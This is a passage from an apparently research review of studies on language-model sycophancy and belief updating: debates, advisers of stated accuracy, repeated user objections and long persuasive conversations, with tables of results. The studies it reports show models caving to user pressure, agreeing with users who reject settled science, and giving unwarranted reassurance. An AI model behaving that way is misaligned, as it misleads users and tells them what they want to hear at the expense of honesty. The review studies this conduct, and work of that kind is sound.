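Debates between models are an intermediate case, with an opponent but no user to please. In one simple theory, they should produce no drift on average. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each model as counting the other models' answers and adjusting its belief to match. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares this to drawing balls from an urn. If an urn holds three red balls and two blue, and you draw one at random and return it with another of the same colour, the share of red rises to 4/6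 with probability 3/5 and falls to 3/6 with probability 2/5, so the average is still 60%. Under a symmetry condition, the models' belief in the correct answer is also a martingale, and it barely changed in the experiments in *Debate or Vote*.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* also shows that belief instead drifts toward the correct answer if models weight each answer by the other model's confidence and confident models are more often right. This drift would be an improvement, even though someone with the answer key could predict it.

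Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, instead asked debaters to estimate their own chances of winning, and the average estimate did change. Ten models debated six policy motions over three rounds. After each speech, both sides privately bet between 0 and 100 on winning, which the researchers treated as a probability. They ran 60 debates in each of four setups.

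| Setup | Average opening bet | Average closing bet |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told that their chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Identical copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% |

By the end of the debates, both sides usually expected to win. Prasad and Nguyen say that both closing bets were above 50% in 61.7% of the 240 debates, but this figure includes only debates in which both bets were between 51% and 75% or both were above 75%. According to their breakdown, another 25.8% had one bet in each range, so the total is 87.5%.

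Only one side can win, so two such bets can't both be good estimates. But a conflict between two reasoners at one moment doesn't show that either changed its mind predictably. Two debaters who both start and finish 80% confident of winning contradict each other throughout without drifting. If both instead go from 40% to 50% in every debate, they drift predictably, even though their final estimates add up to 100%.

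The rise in the average bet is the evidence of foreseeable change. It is clear before the first speech that each debater will face an opponent and have a chance to reply, so the usual course of a debate shouldn't raise its confidence on average. The copies told that their chance of winning was exactly 50% are the clearest case because the prompt fixed the right starting point. The Martingale Score would be of little use here, because if every debater had opened at 50%, a slope couldn't have been calculated without differences in prior credence. The whole rise would have been in the intercept.

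Two of the ten models account for half of the average increase. Gemini 2.0 Flash started at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, well below the opening average of 50.0%, and each gained about 18 points. The other eight models rose by about 4 points on average, and two of them, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, finished where they had started. Some of the overall drift was therefore a correction of bets that had been too low, although Qwen-Max rose to 62%, well past the figure in its prompt.

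A bet may reflect strategy as well as confidence. When a model's private reasoning contained a numerical estimate, a separate evaluator model found that the bet did not match the estimate in 9% to 20% of cases, depending on the setup.

In another experiment with identical copies, Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. The average bet rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points without this instruction. If a small change to the prompt can remove most of the drift, researchers need to use identical instructions in conversations with and without pushback. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of the wording for the effect of the user.

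## Experiments that fix how much an objection should count

A shift toward an objector is capitulation only if it is larger than the objection warrants, and in an ordinary conversation nobody knows how large a shift is warranted. To address this, researchers either tell the model how reliable the objector is or ask it to rate the strength of the evidence. Either way, Bayes' theorem gives the credence the model should reach, which researchers can compare with the credence it reports.

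### Advice of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, told the model how reliable the objection was. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. It answered about three quarters of such questions correctly. They took its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

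A second prompt then told the model that another language model had answered the same question, and stated how often that adviser was right. The researchers invented the adviser, so they could choose both its answer and its accuracy. The advice opposed the model's first answer, supported it, or was blanked out. The stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The prompt also either displayed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model saw every question once in each of the 36 resulting conditions.

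The researchers could hide the first answer because a language model has access to it only if the text is still in its context. They could therefore record the model's initial confidence and then ask again as if it had never answered. This would be impossible with people, who remember what they said.

If the model's confidence in its answer is c and the adviser's accuracy is a, an ideal observer who hears opposing advice should end at

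c × (1 − a) / [c × (1 − a) + (1 − c) × a]

With the first answer hidden, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount under this formula, and supporting advice raised it by 1.095 times the correct amount.

The formula's result falls below 50% exactly when c is smaller than a, so an ideal observer should switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser is more reliable than its own answer. For advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%, the tipping point should therefore come at a confidence of 50%, 60% and 70%. For Gemma 3 12B, again with its answer hidden, it came at 77%, 92% and 96%. The first figure is the most informative because an adviser who is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than chance. Its advice has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the model's confidence, yet the model usually switched to it unless its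 own confidence was above 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues have since published the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with a summary that describes the same overweighting of contradictory advice.

### What unequal reactions do to the average

A model that overreacts to disagreement but not to agreement violates the branch equation. Suppose the model is 75% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate. The adviser will agree with probability 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, and disagree with probability 0.4. An ideal observer's confidence would rise to 87.5% after agreement and fall to 56.25% after disagreement. Weighted by the probability of each response, these average to 75%.

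Now apply the two ratios. The rise of 12.5 points becomes 13.7, and the fall of 18.75 points becomes 48.4, so the model ends at about 89% or 27%. The average is

0.6 × 0.887 + 0.4 × 0.266 = 0.64

A loss of 11 points would be predictable before the model receives any advice. This figure is illustrative, because the ratios are averages over many levels of confidence and accuracy, and the true values for this combination may differ.

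A lack of room to gain confidence doesn't explain why supporting advice had so little extra effect. At 75% confidence there are only 25 points left to gain, so in this example the ratio for supporting advice couldn't exceed 2, while the ratio for opposing advice could reach 4. But the observed ratio for supporting advice was 1.095, well below 2.

A defender of the model might also object that the ideal observer treats the adviser's errors as independent of the model's. According to the prompt, the adviser had learned from exactly the same data, so the two would probably make some of the same mistakes. Suppose they are both right 65% of the time, rather than the 52.5% expected under independence. The model is then right and the adviser wrong in 10% of cases, and the reverse in 5%. After a disagreement, the model should be 67% confident, compared with the 56% given by the formula. Shared training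 would therefore make the model's drop in confidence harder to justify here, but easier to justify when the adviser is the more accurate of the two.

### When the model can see its own answer

The ratio of 2.58 comes from the condition with the first answer hidden, but a chat assistant's earlier answers are normally visible. Averaged over all types of advice, the rate at which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer fell from 32.5% with the first answer hidden to 13.1% with it shown. With opposing advice alone, the rate fell from 85.0% to 39.2%.

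The model's confidence in its answer rose by 21 points when it was shown that answer without any advice. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after a similar effect in people. It also breaks the rule, since a model learns nothing from rereading an answer it has just given. When the researchers said that the displayed answer came from a different model, the effect on switching disappeared.

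The table shows how far each model's final confidence was from the ideal observer's, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model had too little confidence in its first answer.

| Model | No advice, answer hidden | No advice, answer shown | Opposing advice, answer hidden | Opposing advice, answer shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0 | +21 | −30 | +9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −8 | +14 | −34 | +1 |
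| GPT-4o | −15 | +14 | −31 | −25 |

In the condition closest to a real chat, the smaller Gemma model updated too little on average, even after opposing advice, and the larger one updated by almost exactly the right amount. Only GPT-4o updated too much. After opposing advice, it changed its answer in 84% of cases when that answer was visible, only slightly less than the 88% when it was hidden.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that Gemma 3 12B still overreacts to opposition when it can see its answer. They subtract the boost in confidence the model gets from seeing its answer when no advice is given, and find that the remaining change is 2.0 times the ideal one. This subtraction assumes the boost is the same size when someone has just contradicted the answer. Even if it is, the user receives the combined result, in which the two errors, the boost and the overreaction, roughly offset each other.

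The branch equation also shows the combined result, assuming the average errors apply to the same case of a 75% prior and a 70% adviser. With its answer visible, Gemma 3 12B's credence was about 9 points too high after either kind of advice, so its expected credence would rise by about 9 points. GPT-4o's was 5 points too high after support and 25 too low after opposition, so its expected credence would fall by about 7. Gemma therefore shows entrenchment and GPT-4o shows drift toward the objector, although both overreact to opposing advice when their answers are hidden.

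GPT-4o's ratio was 2.44 for opposing advice and 1.08 for support, but the format may account for part of this. In the first column of the table, the model's confidence fell 15 points short even with no advice, so the format alone may explain about half of its 31-point shortfall after opposing advice. The format can't explain the last column, because seeing its answer there should have left the model overconfident. Gemma 3 27B had the highest ratios, 3.40 and 1.26, and the format may account for part of these too.

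None of this advice came from the user. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made the models too deferential in general, but their results would look the same if the models were oversensitive to any contradiction. Stated accuracy is also hard to apply to contested questions. Someone can check an adviser's answers about latitudes and find that 70% are right, but nobody can have that kind of record on whether Japan would have surrendered in 1945.

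### The same opinion from nobody, a stranger and the user

In *BASIL*, Katherine Atwell and colleagues ask the model itself how strong the evidence is, so they don't need a track record. They also vary who holds the opinion, to separate the influence of the user from that of what the user says.

One of their three tasks asks whether an action is moral, such as Anna skipping her friend's wedding because it is too far away. The evidence might be that Anna supports three children and can't take more days off work. The model first gives its credence that the action was moral, and then says how likely the evidence would be if the action were moral and if it were not. Suppose that it answers 50%, 40% and 20%. By Bayes' theorem, its credence after learning the evidence should be

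(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 67%

The researchers then ask the model for its credence after the evidence in three ways. In the neutral version, the prompt presents the evidence as fact and mentions nobody's opinion. The third-party version includes a sentence saying that a person with a common first name believes the action was moral because of this evidence. In the user version, the same sentence begins with "I believe". Suppose the model answers 65%, 70% and 78%.

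Atwell and colleagues calculate two measures from such answers. One is the change in log-odds between versions. From the stranger version to the user version, it is ln(0.78/0.22) − ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.42. The other is the Bayesian error, the distance between an answer and the 67% that follows from the model's own figures. In the user version, it is 11 points. The study averages these errors over many questions by taking the square root of the mean squared error.

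Log-odds are convenient here because a change in them equals the logarithm of the likelihood ratio that would justify it. The table below compares the user with the stranger, and its last column shows the probability a model would give after the shift if it gave 50% in the stranger's version.

| Model | Stranger compared with nobody | User compared with stranger | Credence with the user, starting from 50% |
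|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 | 51.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.183 | 0.201 | 55.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.264 | 0.351 | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.079 | 0.624 | 65.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 | 76.2% |

All six user effects were statistically significant, but the first two were tiny. Attributing the opinion to someone moved GPT-4o-mini much more than making that person the user did. A study comparing only the neutral and user versions would have found a change of 0.398 for this model and might have counted all of it as sycophancy.

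The large effects in the small Llama models may also reflect small changes in probability. A move from 1% to 2% changes the log-odds about as much as a move from 50% to 67%, so small changes near 0% or 100% can produce a high average while barely affecting the branch equation.

The design limits what the experiment can show about pushback in two ways. The user speaks before the model has given them an answer, so the model has nothing to retract. The user also always argues that the outcome is likely or that the action is acceptable, so deference would be hard to distinguish from a general lean toward "yes" that grows when a person is involved. Having half of the users argue the opposite would separate the two.

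### A reference that gives the opinion no weight

The 67% in the example is based only on Anna's children. In the third-party and user versions, the model also learns that a person thinks the action was moral, but the reference answer stays at 67%, as if that opinion were no evidence at all. If people are 1.2 times as likely to approve of moral actions as of immoral ones, the right answer is 71%, and a model that gave it would be scored as having an error of 4 points.

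The versions also differ in wording. The neutral one says "suppose we know" that the evidence is true, while the other two present it only as the speaker's reason. A sensible listener might doubt that reason and update less. The two problems have opposite effects of unknown size, so a larger Bayesian error in the user version doesn't by itself show worse reasoning.

Comparing the user with the stranger avoids most of this problem, because the opinion and the reason stay the same and only the speaker changes. A rational listener could still treat the two versions differently if the user were likely to be better informed, but a stranger's moral judgment of Anna is presumably worth about as much as the user's. If anything, the comparison understates deference, because a user who mentions only the stranger's opinion may seem to share it.

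For the other comparisons, a researcher could correct the reference by asking the model the same two likelihood questions about the speaker's opinion as about the evidence. The model's answers would then also determine how much the opinion should count.

There are also problems with how the reference treats the evidence. About one in six of the calculated posteriors were exactly 0 or 100%, because a model had given something a probability of zero, and no opinion could rationally move a credence from either value. Even before the prompt included anyone's opinion, the models were far from their own references, by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes a user effect of 2 points small by comparison.

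### How deference can make a model look more rational

Adding the user's opinion hardly changed the overall Bayesian error of the better models. It fell by about 1 point for GPT-4o-mini and rose by less than half a point for Claude Haiku 4.5. Atwell and colleagues found larger changes when they took the cases in which the model had moved toward the user and separated them by whether the neutral answer was too high or too low. The user's opinion increased the error when the neutral answer was too high, by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 3 for Haiku, and reduced it when the answer was too low, by 10 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9 for Haiku.

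They describe the second result as right for the wrong reason, which seems correct, but the pattern follows almost entirely from arithmetic. Raising a number moves it further from a target below it and closer to a target above it, unless the increase is so large that it overshoots. Because of that possible overshoot, they predicted that errors in the second group could rise or fall.

Suppose the reference is 80%, the neutral answer is 60%, and the user's approval moves the model to 75%. The error falls from 20 points to 5, but the model still gives the approval more weight than its own likelihoods support. If the user had disapproved, the same deference might have moved the model to 45%, an error of 35 points. A model that underreacts to evidence and defers to users will therefore look more rational when the user approves and much less rational when the user disapproves. Measuring only one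 of these cases, or only the total error, would miss the deference.

Atwell and colleagues also tested a variant that bears on whether models can forecast their own answers, as the branch equation requires. They asked the model how many times out of ten it would give a certain answer if asked repeatedly. These predictions were much less consistent with one another than plain probabilities were. In the neutral version, the Bayesian error rose from 20 points to 42 for GPT-4o-mini and from 27 to 50 for Haiku. The variant changes the wording as well as the task, so it is not a clean measure of self-knowledge. Still, researchers shouldn't assume that a model can reliably predict how far it will move after pushback.

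### The same rebuttal in sequence or side by side

Neither study so far had a user dispute something the model had said. Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested this in *Challenging the Evaluator*. A model answered a question, and a user then challenged it with an argument for a different answer. In the comparison condition, the model saw its original response and the opposing argument together and judged between them. The opposing argument was identical in both conditions, so its content can't account for any difference. The models accepted it more often when it came as a user's rebuttal.

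This comparison sets the weight of the objection without any probabilities from the model or the experimenter. The argument should count equally in both formats, unless the user's choice to make it is also evidence. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model accepts the opposing argument with 30% credence when the arguments appear side by side and 60% when a user offers it as a rebuttal. The odds have risen from 3:7 to 3:2, so the user's decision to object would need a likelihood ratio of 3.5 to justify the change. That is hard to believe if the user is arguing about Japan's surrender from a school textbook.

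The result also seems to conflict with the choice-supportive bias. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, a model was less likely to switch when it could see its own earlier answer, so one might expect models to resist a rebuttal more in a conversation than in a side-by-side comparison. One possible explanation is that an objection from the user outweighs this bias, while a report of another model's answer usually doesn't. But the two experiments used different questions and instructions, so confirming this would require an experiment that varied both the speaker and whether the earlier answer was visible.

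Order could also explain why a model accepts a rebuttal. The rebuttal comes last in the conversation, and a model that favours whatever it read most recently would accept it more often even without deferring to the user. Attributing the same follow-up message to a third party, as *BASIL* does with its opinions, would separate the effect of recency from deference.

### Whether models defend the answers they are sure of

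It is hard to specify how much weight a user's objection deserves when it comes with no argument. But if such objections deserve about the same weight on every question, they should leave the order of a model's credences across questions unchanged. Suppose an objection has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the model's answer. A credence of 90% should then fall to 75%, so the model should keep its answer, while a credence of 60% should fall to 33%, so the model should abandon it.

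In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models defend confident answers more often than doubtful ones. They challenged seven models with sentences such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect" and recorded whether each model kept its answer. A model scores +1 if its confident answers are always the ones it defends more often, and −1 if it does the reverse.

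Averaged over four sets of questions on code, facts, science and mathematics, GPT-4o mini scored 0.88, GPT-4o 0.84, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.56 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Pro's score on the graduate-level science questions was slightly negative. So the models' concessions are not random, and GPT-4o in particular concedes mostly where it was unsure.

GPT-4o's high score doesn't show that it gives way by the right amount. Pal and colleagues deliberately set no ideal rate for giving way, so a model that abandoned 95% of its most confident answers and 99% of its least confident ones could still score +1. The score is therefore compatible with the 25-point overreaction that Kumaran and colleagues measured.

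The scores also depend on how the researcher measures confidence. On short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when confidence came from the probabilities of its answer, which would mean that it was most likely to give up the answers it was surest of. It scored +0.64 when confidence came from how often the answer recurred when the question was repeated. At least one of these measures must be a poor guide to what drives the model's concessions, and using the wrong measure in a branch equation could lead to the wrong conclusion.

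### Taking part in a conversation

A model may favour a user even when the user raises no objection. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 100 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers revealed each post one part at a time.

In the passive condition, the tested model only read the parts. In the active condition, another language model played the post's writer and paraphrased each part, while the tested model replied as an adviser. At intervals, the researchers recorded the probability that the tested model gave to the writer being at fault.

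The models gave a lower probability that the writer was at fault when they took part in the conversation. The gap was widest early on, when the story was mostly background. It narrowed in the larger models as the details came out, but tended to persist in the smaller ones.

The two conditions can be compared without an agreed verdict, so the design is useful for contested questions. The forum's votes also provide a measure of accuracy. By the end, taking part had made the models more accurate about writers whom readers had cleared and less accurate about writers whom readers had blamed. When the two groups were weighted equally, accuracy changed clearly for only two of the seven models. As with the Bayesian error, a bias toward the user can almost disappear from an average when users are right about half the time.

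The simulated writers spoke in a neutral, apologetic or defensive style. The style made no clear difference to the final verdict, but it did affect the replies. Apologetic writers drew more reassurance, and defensive writers drew more sympathy at the other party's expense. In one case, Llama 3B told an apologetic writer that they had done nothing wrong, although the forum had judged them at fault. A separate model reviewed the conversations and judged many of the supportive remarks unwarranted by the facts given up to that point. The share of unwarranted remarks was highest for defensive writers, at 72%.

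The model's replies stay in the conversation, so they may cause part of the drift. Gemma's 21-point boost shows how strongly a model's own words can affect it. The design can't separate this effect from that of having a user present, or from that of small changes the simulator made to the story. Running the conversation with neutral acknowledgments in place of the model's replies would help separate them.

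Conversation can also make models' judgments worse for reasons other than deference. In a second task, simulated patients described their symptoms accurately, and the models had to judge how urgent each case was. Five of the seven models gave the correct level of urgency a probability 5 to 17 points lower after a conversation than after reading the same symptoms. Researchers who find a shift during a conversation should therefore check whether it goes toward the user's view or only away from the right answer.

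### Whether size and newer training help

All of these experiments compare a model under social influence with some standard of good updating, so it matters how well models update when no one is trying to influence them. The evidence on this is mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) asked models from five families for their priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate conversations, and found that larger and more capable models updated more coherently. These models had been trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants, so the result doesn't show how an assistant behaves when a user objects.

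Their measure, which they also call a Bayesian correlation coefficient, shows whether larger updates occur where they should, but not whether the updates are the right size. The correlation would still be perfect if every update were 2.58 times too big. Samanta and colleagues found this kind of problem in a task where models predicted the next toss of a biased coin. Larger models were better at telling the coins apart, but they often made predictions too close to 0 or 100%. In *BASIL*, model size made little difference to Bayesian error.

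Pal and colleagues found large errors even when the evidence was medical data rather than someone's opinion, so there was no one to flatter. They gave models part of a patient's medical record, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. The typical gap between the models' new probabilities and the Bayesian ones ranged from 24 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For all six models other than GPT-4o, the new probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the first one. The Bayesian probabilities may be unreliable, because they depend on the model's judgment of how likely a whole set of measurements would be. But for those six models they predicted the diagnosis better than the stated probabilities did, so they must have captured something that the models' answers left out.

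Most of the models in these studies are old. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-preview and the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 from the first half of 2025. *BayesBench* appeared in July 2026 but tested only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. The most recent model in any of these experiments is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It also had the smallest user effect in *BASIL*, but one small model is not enough to show a trend. Shapira and colleagues found a wide gap between two later models from the same company, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which suggests that results from one recent model are a poor guide even to closely related models.

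## Long conversations on questions without an agreed answer

People who care about a contested question rarely stop after one objection, so researchers have also studied conversations of 5 to 25 turns. Most of these studies record which side a model takes or how firmly, but not a probability. These records can show that a model moves toward its users' views, but they can't easily show that it moves further than the users' arguments warrant.

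### One topic, three users

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's opinion stays the same when the user's opinion changes. They wrote 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese. Fifteen concerned politics and values, such as whether the death penalty is justified, and eleven concerned Brazil's economy. Six were philosophical, and six concerned settled science, such as the shape of the Earth. For each claim, Claude Opus 4.6 played three users, one who agreed, one who disagreed and one who was undecided, and improvised their messages over five turns.

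Each user appeared in two modes. In the direct mode, a user with a view declared it at the start, and every user asked for the model's opinion and pressed harder at each turn. In the indirect mode, the user never asked for an opinion. A user with a view just argued for it with facts and examples, while the undecided user explored both sides and pressed the model to weigh them. This came to 228 conversations for each of 13 models.

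A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, then classified the tested model's last reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it, neutral or refusing to engage. Nogueira and colleagues combined the three verdicts on each topic into one of nine labels. A model had a fixed position if it took the same side in at least two of the three conversations and never took the opposite side. If it sided with both the agreeing and the disagreeing user, they labelled it a sycophant on that topic, regardless of its reply to the undecided user.

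The table gives the share of topics with each label for eight of the models.

| Model | Sycophant, direct | Sycophant, indirect | Fixed position, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34% | 95% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 66% | 92% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 87% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 76% | 21% |
| Grok 4.2 | 45% | 63% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 37% | 55% |
| Kimi K2 | 32% | 24% | 61% |
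| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 8% | 61% |

Across the 13 models, the median share of topics on which a model was sycophantic rose from 50% in the direct mode to 79% in the indirect mode. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold increase, but the medians differ by a factor of 1.6. In the indirect mode, ten of the 13 models followed the user on most topics.

Running both sides of every topic makes this result hard to dismiss. A model that generally leans toward "yes" would not get the sycophant label, because the label requires rejecting the claim for one of the users. Opposite drifts can cancel in the branch equation, but not here, because the label depends on both drifts.

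Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted best, and it also had the smallest user effect in *BASIL*. But Nogueira and colleagues report that it often pushed back against whichever side the user took, more than any other model did. A predictable shift violates conservation of expected evidence whether it is toward or away from the user, so a low sycophancy rate doesn't guarantee coherence.

### Whether the arguments earned the shift

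A verdict doesn't show how far a model moved. Suppose one model starts at 50% and moves to 60% with a supporter and 40% with an opponent, while another moves from 50% to 95% and 5%. If the judge counts 60% as agreement, both models are classed as sycophantic on that topic. The first model's shift might be reasonable, since it had no firm view and the shift followed five turns of argument from a capable model.

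That excuse is weakest where the science is settled. In the indirect mode, some models sided with users who argued against vaccines, human-caused climate change or evolution. The usual arguments against these are well known, so hearing them should barely change a credence that starts near certainty.

However, the judge may sometimes have mistaken politeness for agreement. In the indirect mode, nobody asks the model for its position, so the judge has to infer one from its reactions. When Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, the models validated the user in 85% of their replies but kept their original claim in 65%. Even among replies that contained an apology, 59% kept the claim. When four different judges rated a sample of Nogueira and colleagues' conversations, all four agreed on 70% of them.

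If models respond to the quality of arguments, better arguers should move them more. Nogueira and colleagues took 200 cases in which a model had taken a side on a claim while talking with an undecided user, and had a new user, played by a language model, argue the opposite side. The model reversed its verdict in 71% of cases when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user, and in 59% when either Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sabiazinho-4, a smaller Brazilian model, did. Where the model had been neutral, the three arguers persuaded it in 84%, 81% and 77% of conversations, respectively.

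The researchers conclude that an arguer's skill appears to matter only when the model already has an opinion. But the gap between the strongest and weakest arguers was 12 points in the first experiment and 6 in the second. The difference between those gaps has a standard error of about 7 points if the conversations are independent, so the data don't settle the question. Even a weak arguer usually reversed a position the model had taken.

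Conservation of expected evidence limits how often a coherent model can expect to change sides. If a verdict of "disagree" means a credence below 50%, a model that starts with a credence of c and knows what kind of opponent is coming can expect to end below 50% at most 2 × (1 − c) of the time. This is because its final doubt (1 minus its credence) must average 1 − c, and every reversal requires a doubt of more than one half. A model that starts at 80% can therefore expect a reversal at most 40% of the time, and a reversal rate of 71% is coherent only if the starting credences average about 65% or less. Nogueira and colleagues recorded no credences, so nobody can apply this limit to their data, but they could have made it possible by asking the model for its credence after the user's first message.

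They did have the judge rate every reply in a sample of 300 conversations. In the direct mode, replies to users with a view matched the user's side 22% of the time at the first turn and 71% at the fifth. In the indirect mode, the figures were 41% and 78%. A model with a fixed opinion on every topic would match one of the two opposed users, and so score 50%. If a share m of the final replies follow the user and the rest express fixed opinions, then

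matching replies = m + (1 − m) / 2

This makes m 42% in the direct mode and 56% in the indirect mode. Final replies that stay neutral or oppose the user would make m larger.

The rise from 22% to 71% resembles foreseeable drift, because the user declared a side in the first message. But most models at first declined to take sides in the direct conversations, and by the fourth turn they had given the undecided user an opinion 96% of the time. A model could assign a claim a 55% probability throughout, yet first say that it has no opinion and later say that it agrees. This would explain much of the rise, but not the 42% of replies that followed the user, since such a model would give both users the same opinion.

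Chance also explains some of the changes. When the researchers ran 148 conversations twice with identical settings, the verdicts matched 79% of the time. Random variation of that size could easily cause a single topic to be mislabeled, but it could not produce reversals in 59% to 71% of cases.

### An assigned opinion and a repeated objection

*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models change sides when a user disagrees without giving any arguments. Its benchmark, SYCON-Bench, includes debates on 100 contested questions, chosen to be less polarising than most. The researchers told each model which side to defend. The user then sent the same message four times, saying "I do not agree with your argument" and asking for a reply of about 250 words. After each reply, GPT-4o judged whether the model was still on its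 assigned side.

The benchmark has two measures. *Turn of flip* is the average turn at which a model first leaves its side. *Number of flips* is the average number of times it changes sides between consecutive replies, up to four. One model averaged 0.83 on turn of flip, which is impossible if the first turn counts as 1, so the measure is best read as the number of turns a model held its side, up to five.

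| Model | Turn of flip | Number of flips |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 4.97 | 0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.16 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 2.63 |

The scores seem fairly repeatable. Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, reran the debates and found a turn of flip of 3.18 for Gemma-2-9B, compared with 3.25 originally, and 2.77 for Llama-3.1-8B.

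A rational listener can treat a user's persistence as weak evidence, but that evidence always favors the same side. Qwen2.5-7B changed sides 2.6 times on average in response to four identical messages, so it must often have returned to its original side after hearing the objection again, which nothing the user said could justify.

The result is harder to interpret for the models that flipped only once, because the opinion they gave up had been assigned to them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reproduces a debate in which the model must defend putting space colonisation ahead of deep-sea exploration. The model begins by answering yes and by the fifth turn argues the opposite. If it had given the claim a 30% probability from the start, its last reply would be closer to its own view than its first. The paper describes the assigned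 side as the affirmative one, so the user always argues for "no". Assigning the model each side in half of the debates would show whether it gives in to users or leans toward "no".

The instructions also affect the turn of flip. Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.10 when told to think independently and 4.02 when told to reason as a person called Andrew. That difference is larger than the one between most pairs of models in the table.

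Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that SYCON-Bench doesn't separate yielding from justified updating, and their benchmark scores the two separately. In one of their examples, a team lead wants the model to say that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should hold its position if the team lead just insists, but change it if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. A language model judges whether a new reason warrants a change. That is easy for a verified admission, but on a contested question the dispute is over how much a reason should count.

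### Ten rounds of debate and a long book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, had pairs of models argue for ten rounds and asked them the same question before and after. Half of the 60 questions were moral dilemmas. The others were requests that one model in the pair accepted and the other refused on safety grounds.

GPT-5 changed its answer after 54.7% of debates, DeepSeek V3.1 after 44.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B after about 25% each. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 with relevant facts, the figure rose to 72.7%. On a 0-to-100 agreement scale, GPT-5 moved an average of 29 points away from its starting side after debates, and Claude 4 Sonnet moved 19.

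These shifts are large, but they could have causes other than sycophancy. The partner could have had good arguments, and nobody measured how good they were. On the safety questions, a model that first accepted a harmful request and then agreed to refuse it has improved. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often persuaded its partner that a request might be harmful. Their scale also counts any movement away from the starting side as a success for the persuader. Random error in the first answer can produce such movement even without persuasion, just as it biases a regression slope.

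The timing of the changes is consistent with a rational listener as well as a sycophantic one. In the persuasion experiments, the models' stated opinions changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, as one would expect if the partner made its best points first. The actions the models chose when given tasks and tools kept changing as the conversations grew longer.

The same study had models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, half of it conservative and half progressive, without anyone arguing with them. On 51 survey questions, Grok 4 changed its answer 27.2% of the time, and all the models tended to move toward the politics of what they had read. A model that can recognize a text's politics should allow for the text being one-sided.

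Geng and colleagues then tested whether the arguments caused the shift. For a small set of conservative texts and questions on which Grok 4 had changed its answer 90% of the time, they deleted the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 still changed its answer 90% of the time. This suggests that the general slant of a text can change a model's answer without any argument about the question itself, though the researchers chose the sentences by similarity of meaning and may have missed relevant ones. A user's tone and politics might have the same effect in a conversation, so a test of how a model responds to pushback has to separate their effect from that of the user's reasons.

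### Twenty-five turns with a user who is wrong

Five or ten turns may be too few to show how a model behaves with a determined user. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user for up to 25 turns, adapting each message to the previous reply from the model being tested. The simulated user chose from 24 tactics, 23 of which were fallacies. One hundred of the questions rested on a false factual claim, and another hundred took a stereotype for granted. A conversation ended when the model being tested asserted the false claim or stereotype as its own view, which Tang and colleagues call a collapse.

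| Model | False fact, by turn 5 | False fact, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
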